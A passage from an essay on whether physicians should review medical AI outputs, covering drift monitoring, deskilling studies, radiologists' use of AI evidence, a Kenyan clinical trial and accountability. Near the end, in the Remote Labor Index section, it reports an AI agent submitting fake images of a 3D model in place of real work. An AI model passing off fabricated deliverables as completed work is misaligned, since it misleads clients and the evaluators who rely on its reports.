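| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

In the two months before the first case, the share of patients with an alert never reached 10%. A monitor tracking this share across all 24 hospitals would have shown something unusual by the end of the second week and an obvious change by the end of the third. That is perhaps a week or two before Michigan acted, though the nurses may have complained some time earlier. A monitor tracking only the number of alerts would have been slower, because the hospitals were emptying and the number hardly changed in the first two weeks.

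The monitor could not have explained the change. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and may have needed more alerts. Deciding whether the model was failing required people who knew about the new disease. Nurses had a strong reason to report this failure because unnecessary alerts interrupt their work. A model that stopped producing alerts for patients with sepsis would have bothered them much less.

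Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital committee track software updates, patient characteristics and the model's accuracy, and run a model silently in a new setting before anyone relies on it. They also recommend that frontline staff report what the committee can't easily see, such as an unfamiliar group of patients or a new way of filling in records. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction. But everyone may miss a slow change, like the intensive-care model's decline over nine years, unless someone compares results from different years.

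Monitoring an AI's outputs can also fail completely. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI classified 60% of the recordings as abnormal in the first block, then 70%, 60% and 50% in the next three. A hospital tracking those rates would have seen no reason to worry, although the AI misclassified every recording in the last block.

Counting how often physicians disagreed with the AI would have worked much better. If people are right about 80% of the time without help, their first answers would have differed from the AI's on roughly a quarter of the recordings in the first block and on 80% in the last. Judging first did not protect the participants from bad advice, but a hospital that collected their first answers could have detected the AI's failure, which most participants missed.

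A hospital could ask physicians to judge a small random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. If they start to disagree with the AI more often, the hospital could have physicians review every case or switch the AI off. Sampling takes far less work than reviewing every case and adds few errors when conditions are normal, but it depends on having physicians who can still do the task unaided.

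## How relying on AI weakens the skills that review needs

Physicians who read nearly every case with an AI may gradually lose the ability to read cases without it. Engineers met this problem decades earlier in power stations and chemical plants. In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

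Human operators have to take over when an automatic system fails. An operator who runs a plant by hand every day makes a few well-timed adjustments. After a long spell of only watching, the same operator overcorrects, and then can't easily tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from the corrections. Takeovers also demand more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

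The operator's other task is monitoring. A company installs an automatic controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is too strong for professional work because reviewers and AI often make different mistakes. But her points about practice and later generations apply to radiologists as much as to plant operators.

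Her points about speed apply less well. A plant operator may have only seconds to react but needs up to half an hour to work out what the process is doing. An endocrinologist starts from scratch with each thyroid nodule and can usually take more time over a difficult one. A human in the loop also handles every case, whereas a human on the loop may go months without making a decision. Reviewing therefore provides some practice, though judging a finished answer exercises less of the skill than producing one.

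### Fading skills, missing skills and lost confidence

Deskilling means losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers it the most visible kind of harm to learners' skills, because people fail tests they once passed, and the easiest to fix, because they can resume practicing. Trainees who work with AI from the start may never learn the skill, which some writers call never-skilling. This is harder to detect because there is no earlier score to compare with.

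People can also lose confidence while keeping their skill. Eric Poon of Duke Health told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Newsweek). That discomfort doesn't show that anyone has become worse at medicine. In the heart-sound experiment, confidence fell but unaided accuracy did not. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) uses a three-wave survey to infer that skills eroded, but the survey recorded how confident people felt, not how well they performed.

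An endocrinologist whose skill has faded is worse at telling the AI's wrong readings from its right ones, so they catch fewer of its errors and may override more of its correct readings. One who has only lost confidence overrides the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong. More practice would help with faded skill, but an endocrinologist who lacks confidence may only need to see their own results.

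### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four clinics in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

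The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. In it, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas.

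| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The middle column casts doubt on the claim that AI caused the Polish decline, because even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Deskilling could explain this only if it reduced detection by more than the AI improved it. Budzyń and colleagues accept that possibility, and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at finding adenomas.

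A simpler explanation for the drop in detection is that the clinics' work changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

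The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying. Among the 19 doctors, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop in detections. Some of the women's drop may reflect an unusually good period followed by an ordinary one.

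Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not decline, but they were so rare that the confidence interval for the change includes a fall of almost half. This weakens Margondai and colleagues' objection that the lack of a decline is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues note that their doctors had stopped using AI by then, while the Polish doctors were still using it on some days and not others. The Polish effect may therefore be temporary. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The results also can't exclude a fall in their rate from 28% to about 23%.

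A three-year study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and adds that the research team included developers of the AI. Together, the results of the three studies fit reduced effort on days without AI better than a lasting loss of skill. The researchers behind the Polish study called it hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). None of these studies followed doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI from the beginning.

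### Learning with AI from the start

The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who uses AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half were given an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors in it and understanding the library's main ideas. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

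The quiz tested the skills a person needs to review AI-written code, and the gap between the groups was widest on finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because they had run into errors and fixed them unaided. Scores also varied with how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six patterns of use. In three of them, people asked for explanations or thought the problem through, and averaged between 65% and 86%. In the other three, they left most of the work to the AI and averaged between 24% and 39%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scorers may have been more motivated to begin with.

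Schools show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, some with an AI that would give the answer on request. When the researchers removed the AI without warning, the people who had been given it did worse on three further problems and gave up more readily.

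AI does not always weaken skills. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews trials in which it made no difference to later unaided scores or raised them. In one, 187 dental students trained for a week with instructional videos, and those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided test of operating skills. ChatGPT could explain the procedures but couldn't perform them for the students. AI seems to harm learning mainly when it does the part of the task that the learner needs to practise, as when a junior doctor spends all day reviewing diagnoses that AI has already made.

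These experiments lasted from under an hour to a few months, so how far such gaps would grow over a medical training is unknown.

### Manual flying

Airlines have a longer record of the same problem. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in handling errors. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This suggests that skill loss could be a serious problem in professions whose work is almost entirely thinking.

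Long experience gives limited protection against losing skills. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a precision approach by hand better than total flying experience did. If the same holds in medicine, a hospital should not assume that its senior doctors can take over from an AI because they once did the work unaided. Merely encouraging pilots to fly manually also had little verifiable effect. In 2016 government auditors found that the aviation agency could not determine how often pilots did so.

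### How the loss feeds on itself

When reviewers lose skill, review can look useless, and an organisation that thinks review is useless will spend less on maintaining skill. Suppose an AI is wrong on 15% of 10,000 thyroid nodules, and an endocrinologist catches 40% of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct readings. Review corrects 600 errors and adds 425. After a few years of rarely reading nodules unaided, the endocrinologist catches only 25% of the errors. Review now corrects 375 errors and still adds 425, even though the AI has not improved.

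A hospital that measured this could correctly conclude that its current reviewers do harm, but not that well-practised reviewers would too. If it cuts the time for review in response, the catch rate will probably fall further. The forecast by Emanuel and his co-authors that AI alone will pull ahead could therefore come true partly because hospitals act on it.

The loop can occur even when no one is careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation that bears the full cost of every missed error and knows that skills fade. People and an automated checker look for errors together, and the organisation decides how much practice to pay for.

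| Automated checker | Practice kept | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | After ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the better checker, the organisation stops paying for practice because people add so little while the checker works. This is reasonable on average, since over a long period that includes failures the organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the weaker checker. However, the harm is concentrated at the start of each failure. These figures come from a simulation with assumed costs, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to predict the size of its effect.

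If AI keeps improving, losing review skills matters only where a practised person would still do better than the alternatives. In routine review, practised people lose that advantage once the AI's error rate drops below the break-even rate for well-practised reviewers. Below that rate, further loss of skill strengthens the case against review but changes little for patients. Skill then matters mainly when the AI fails or is unavailable. Even then, keeping people in practice is worthwhile only if practice preserves the skill, retraining would take too long, and no second system is ready to take over.

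### Skills that may be safe to lose

At the conference Tanner reports on, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, described an earlier scare of this kind. He had worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when a complication arose. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer needed to, because they could treat many of those complications with the newer techniques.

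Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) report in *Chest auscultation* that skill with the stethoscope declined among students and hospital doctors before AI arrived, as X-rays and ultrasound took over. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors who leave polyp-spotting to AI may use their attention better, for example by inspecting the bowel more completely. The researchers consider this reliance harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

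These are good reasons not to preserve every skill, but Chehade's surgical example supports giving up diagnostic skills less than it first appears to. Many complications no longer need open surgery, but some may, and patients who had one of these during the transition to keyhole surgery depended on surgeons trained in the open method. A surgeon can also see that a keyhole operation is going badly without being able to perform the open version, whereas someone who can't read a scan unaided is much less likely to notice that an AI has misread it.

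### Outages and cyberattacks

Emanuel himself acknowledged to Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who do not rely solely on AI, in case a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline. More accurate AI does not reduce this need, because an outage can make even a very accurate model unavailable.

Retraining that begins during an outage comes too late for the first patients. In a simple example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, people lose 10% of their capability each month and new training takes four months to have an effect, so an organisation must start with about 37% more capability than the minimum it needs. Most hospital outages are much shorter than four months, so the doctors on duty will have to manage with the skills they already have.

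During an outage, a hospital can postpone routine colonoscopies but must still treat strokes. It most needs to preserve the skills that urgent care requires, in enough people to cover every shift. Doctors can also act on weaker suspicions than usual. In the same model, when the checker fails, the organisation with the better checker detects 21.5% of errors if it accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if it accepts them on 20%. Patients would undergo more unnecessary tests until the outage ended.

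### What practice costs

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Patients bear some of the risk of these periods. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure holds in ordinary practice, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies done without AI. Several studies of routine care found a smaller benefit or none, which would make the periods without AI less risky for patients.

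Doctors who read images can keep practicing without making patients worse off if they record their own answer before the hospital uses the AI's. Suppose an endocrinologist is right on 80% of nodules alone and the AI on 92%. If the hospital acted on the endocrinologist's unaided readings of 500 nodules a year, about 60 more patients would get a wrong result than if it used the AI's. Recording an answer first avoids those extra errors and takes about 42 hours a year, at five minutes per nodule. The hospital also learns how accurate its doctors are unaided. But doctors may not try as hard when they know the AI's answer will be used. Budzyń and colleagues mention a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

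Simulation avoids the risk to patients. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of an industrial plant, but that training fast reactions needed an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Libraries of old scans and planted errors have the same limit. Bainbridge also saw that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because it gives people the least practice.

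Trainees need to work through some cases before seeing the AI's answer, which takes longer and requires a supervisor. AI may reduce the extra time and supervision if it coaches trainees instead of giving them answers. In a very small trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, four radiology residents who trained with a diagnostic AI averaged 52 on a test of reading breast ultrasound, compared with 54 for four taught by an expert and 38 for four who studied alone. Feedback that discourages people from asking AI for answers also helps, but in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) it only brought their unaided scores close to those of people who had never had AI.

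Some regulators make practice compulsory. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. Operators also take an operating test every year. A hospital could set similar rules for its reviewers, but the test is more important than the hours. A useful test must include cases the AI got wrong and count false alarms as well as misses. Even a test with 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that don't would reveal only a large decline in one person's skill, so a hospital would need to combine results across reviewers or over several years to detect smaller ones.

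## What professionals contribute that accuracy scores leave out

Tests of reviewers, like most trials that compare doctors with AI, begin partway through the job. Before an endocrinologist or an AI can classify a thyroid nodule, someone has to get the patient into the clinic, ask about symptoms, order the ultrasound and decide that the nodule needs investigating. Researchers also have to agree on what counts as a right answer. Afterwards, someone has to explain the result, help the patient choose what to do, and carry out that choice.

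A doctor who classifies nodules less accurately than the AI may still do the rest of this work better. That alone doesn't justify having the doctor approve every classification, because most of the work happens before or after the AI classifies the nodule.

### Gathering facts and questioning the request

Google's AMIE got much better ratings than physicians for taking a patient's history in simulated consultations, although this looks like a human strength. Even *Beyond autonomy* states that AMIE outperformed primary care physicians in diagnostic dialogue.

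AMIE's lead could be smaller with real patients, who may be embarrassed about drinking or forget to mention a medicine. Simulated patients have a prepared story and no reason to hide any of it. The consultations also took place by text, so the physicians could not examine patients or hear them hesitate. But AI also did well with real patients in the 461 visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite, so physicians can no longer assume that they ask better questions. They still have an advantage when a fact can only be learned through a physical examination, though these studies did not measure how much such facts improve decisions.

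Noticing that someone has asked the wrong question is harder to study, because a scored test needs a question with an agreed answer. Suppose a doctor orders a chest X-ray and asks only whether the patient has pneumonia. The X-ray shows a cloudy patch, but the patient has no cough, which makes cancer more likely. A radiologist who correctly answers "no" gets full marks even without mentioning the possible cancer, which the doctor needed to know about.

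The closest evidence comes from office work. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own regular tasks, such as planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. After newer versions of both came out, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. People were still better at these tasks as a whole, but the scores do not show how much of the gap came from models misjudging a task's purpose.

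### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

An experiment in radiology measured the value of a professional's extra information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

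For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists assessed every patient, and an abnormality counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. They had seen the clinical history, which probably favoured radiologists who had seen it too.

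Most of the radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once. The other 68 read the same X-rays both with and without the AI's predictions, so the researchers could see how the predictions changed each radiologist's judgment of each patient.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, but showing them the clinical history did, slightly. Their probabilities were about 22 percentage points away from the panel's verdict on average, and the history reduced this distance by 4%, or roughly one point.

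The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since their probabilities moved 18% closer to its predictions when they could see them. Its advice helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × (AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

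The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. An ideal radiologist would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the evidence from the AI that they did not already have.

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, an estimated 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

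Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by four. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 30%. If the prediction was based entirely on something the radiologist hadn't considered, the right answer would be 50%, so the radiologist adjusted too little. If it was based only on a shadow the radiologist had already considered, the right answer would still be 20%, so the radiologist shouldn't have adjusted at all.

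Giving the AI too little weight could not have done harm by itself, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. The harm came from counting shared evidence twice, the mistake that Amin and colleagues built into their mathematical model. Emanuel's explanation, that doctors reject good advice, covers only the underweighting. Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance, so it is less secure than the finding about average accuracy.

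They then worked out who should read each X-ray for one common abnormality, based on the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If missing the abnormality costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly the ones where the AI is unsure. They should read most of those without seeing its prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate division of cases reduces errors and saves $4.90 per patient.

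Having a radiologist read with the AI's advice was rarely the best choice. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both a radiologist and the AI. Without such training, the results support dividing cases between radiologists and AI rather than having a person review the AI's answers. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the paper, has joined Topol in calling for a clear separation of roles between the two.

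Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the result applies to generative AI. A radiologist who asks a language model why it suspects an abnormality might learn that it is relying on the same shadow, which a probability alone would not show.

### How long the information advantage lasts

The radiologists knew more than the AI because they had notes that it lacked. Privacy rules required someone to check such notes by hand before researchers could use them for training, which made large collections hard to assemble. This is a practical obstacle, and language models such as the one in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency study can already work from patients' written records.

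If an AI can read the whole record, a doctor can add information only by knowing something that isn't in it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.85. Combining its predictions with the judgments of radiologists who had the clinical history would have raised that only to 0.88 at best, and the gain would probably be smaller if the AI had the history too.

But a clinician still has to write the record that the AI reads. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a system in Kenya that read everything clinicians typed about a patient except identifying details. If a clinician did not ask about weight loss, or saw that a child was listless but did not type it, the system could not use that information. A good observer therefore improves the AI's answer without reviewing it, much as analysts'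 forecasts improved the stock-forecasting model.

This advantage will also shrink as AI takes patients' histories itself and clinics add cameras and sensors. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar says the debate will change entirely once AI can competently handle a senior resident's range of tasks, though in 2025 he thought it was "not there yet".

### Aims, reassurance and follow-through

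Whether a patient should have follow-up depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss, as well as on the chance of disease. From radiologists' recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues inferred that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss. A radiologist with that view should recommend follow-up whenever the chance of disease is above one in three. A patient who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should want it only when the chance is above one in two. At a 40% chance, the radiologist would recommend follow-up and the patient would not want it, and a more accurate AI could not settle that disagreement.

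The radiologists had never met these patients, so the ratio reflects the radiologists' priorities. Professionals can help clients pursue their aims only if they find out what those aims are, and an AI could also ask about them. It is plausible that clients need a professional for this, particularly when they are frightened or do not yet know what they want, but neither this experiment nor the comparisons in the JAMA article tested whether professionals do it better than AI.

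Evidence on reassurance is also indirect. In the Kenyan trial, patients were equally satisfied whether or not their clinician used AI. But the AI worked in the background, on a screen they never saw, so the trial does not show how patients would feel about having no clinician. John Whyte's doubt that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them is an opinion, and AMIE's high ratings are a reason not to assume it holds for every kind of visit.

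The trial provides more evidence about how decisions are carried out. Clinicians newly diagnosed 285 adults with high blood pressure, but only 59 (21%) started treatment. They classified about 3,000 patients as at risk of diabetes and tested 5% of them. AI did not significantly change any of these rates. Some patients may have needed another blood pressure reading before treatment, and others may have refused or been unable to pay. Whatever the reasons, a better diagnosis would have done little for patients who got no further care. Someone has to arrange the test, persuade the patient to come back and make sure the medicine is affordable. Software can do some of this, and a nurse may do the rest as well as a physician.

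### Better records and patients' health

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* objects that improving a process does not necessarily improve patients' health. Some processes reliably lead to better outcomes, but hospitals have adopted others on weak evidence. The JAMA article mostly measures processes, such as choosing the right tests.

The Kenyan trial measured both processes and outcomes in 16 clinics, where clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without AI Consult, a system built on GPT-4o that checked their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The analysis covered 9,347 patients.

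| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Odds with AI, relative to without (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

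In the raw figures, treatment failed slightly more often with AI, but it failed less often after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. Ranji concludes that the process improved but the outcome did not, which is a little too strong. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds, so although the trial did not detect a benefit, it could have missed a worthwhile one.

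Experts judged the diagnoses and plans by reading the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing. The same caution applies to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which studied a nearly identical tool in the same clinics. Agweyu and colleagues report that the tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment, which are also measures of process.

Clinicians in the trial could also ignore the advice, and often did. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system showed a red signal. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of the cases, but the clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of the cases. If those judgments are right, the clinicians may have prevented some of the benefit, as Emanuel would expect.

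Defenders of AI can also reply that Ranji's objection applies to physicians' review, because researchers have rarely tested its effect on patients' outcomes either. According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, the Kenyan trial was one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. It compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not. To test review, researchers would have to compare patients whose AI-recommended treatment went ahead automatically with patients whose treatment waited for a physician's approval.

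Agweyu and colleagues estimate that such a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions in these clinics. Reviewers are supposed to prevent these events, so a hospital that requires review as protection against rare disasters is unlikely to have outcome data showing that the review works.

### Completed projects and whole jobs

Freelance work is a broader test than a medical case because the AI has to deliver something a client would accept. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real projects, including architecture, video, game design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

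| Date | Best AI agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from results accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the July result comes from *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The agents' tools and budgets also changed between tests, so better models account for only part of the rise. The improvement is still very fast, and an argument that AI could not do real work, based on the 2.5% figure, would have been badly out of date within a year.

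Even so, the best agent fell short on more than half of the projects, and a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. The professional who had already completed each project supplied a written brief and all the necessary files, so the client's wishes were clear from the start, whereas a freelancer often has to work them out. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required talking to the client, working in a team or doing anything physical.

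These exclusions cover a large part of what professionals do, but they do not prove that people are better at the missing work. The benchmark also leaves out back-end software development, for example, only because evaluators could not easily judge it on their website. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business school professor Ethan Mollick also notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs, though he calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

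The index's July test also provides evidence about checking. A second AI, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back. The benchmark's developers credited this loop with turning extra computing budget into better work. AI did much worse as the final judge, rating GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times what human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself. Checking every output was clearly useful, and people were still needed at the time to establish whether the work was good enough. But the AI was far less reliable than the professionals, so these results do not show that people would improve the work of an AI that outperformed them.

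### Which contributions require checking every output

Most of what professionals add outside the scored task can reach the client without a rule that they must approve each AI output.

| Contribution | When a person can make it | When they would need to see the AI's output first |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Before the AI answers | If the answer reveals that an unrecorded fact matters |
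| Questioning the request | Before the AI starts | If only the answer shows that the request was wrong |
| Finding out the client's aims | Before the AI recommends anything | If the client's aims depend on the options available |
| Persuading and reassuring | After the AI answers | Always, but to explain it, with no need for a veto |
| Carrying out the decision | After the client agrees | Always, and they may notice a reason to stop |

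The exceptions in the last column do occur. A patient whose endocrinologist tells her that her nodule is benign may mention for the first time that her father had thyroid cancer. Nobody would have learned this if the result had just gone into her file. The endocrinologist can add the fact to the record and run the analysis again instead of overruling the AI, so that the new information changes the answer only as much as it should. An override is necessary when the AI cannot use the fact, as with the model that took only X-rays as input, or when there is no time to rerun the analysis.

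Sending a case back with a new fact is also safer than overruling the AI on a hunch, because the doctor has to state what information the AI lacked. Most of the harmful overrides in the trials came from people who had the same information as the AI and interpreted it differently. A hospital could let doctors return any case with new information, but require a second opinion when they merely disagree with the AI.

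Wachter's comparison of physicians to doormen is therefore a good argument for keeping physicians, but a weaker one for making them approve diagnoses. A hospital could let AI choose the diagnosis and still employ a physician to examine the patient beforehand and discuss the options afterwards. It would have to pay for that time, and some of the work might suit a nurse or social worker better. The patient can also refuse the treatment, so a human still decides whether the AI's recommendation takes effect, even if no professional has approved it.

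## Who answers for the decision

Accountability has at least four parts: giving reasons, bearing blame or liability, hearing an appeal and putting things right. Most of them don't depend on a physician approving every AI reading beforehand, although many people conclude that accountability requires this. Suppose an AI reads a patient's thyroid nodule as benign, and two years later it turns out to be cancer. The patient may want to know why, and she may want someone to take the blame or pay compensation. She would have liked a chance to question the result while there was still time. She also wants the hospital to treat her and prevent the same error in other patients.

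A hospital can give reasons for an AI's reading of a scan even if no physician reviewed it at the time. If the patient complains, a specialist can look at the scan and explain what the AI missed, and the hospital can explain why it relied on the AI and how often the AI had been wrong. A physician who approved the reading in ten seconds could add little to that. But if a decision depends on the patient's own priorities, someone has to weigh them before deciding, or the hospital will have no honest reasons to give later.

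Legal liability doesn't require a human reviewer, since a court can order a hospital or a developer to pay. Moral blame is fair only towards someone who could have acted differently. That person may be the executive who bought the AI tool without testing it on the hospital's own patients.

An appeals process needs human reviewers only for contested decisions, but people must suspect a mistake before they appeal. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation knows at once, while a patient who is wrongly told that her nodule is benign has no reason to object. Appeals can therefore replace routine review much better for refusals than for false reassurance, which a hospital can discover only through audits or by following up its patients.

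Remedying a wrong decision takes money and the power to change the system, and individual reviewers usually have neither. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County corrected many wrong risk scores one family at a time, apparently without finding the fault that caused them.

### The argument that physicians must own treatment decisions

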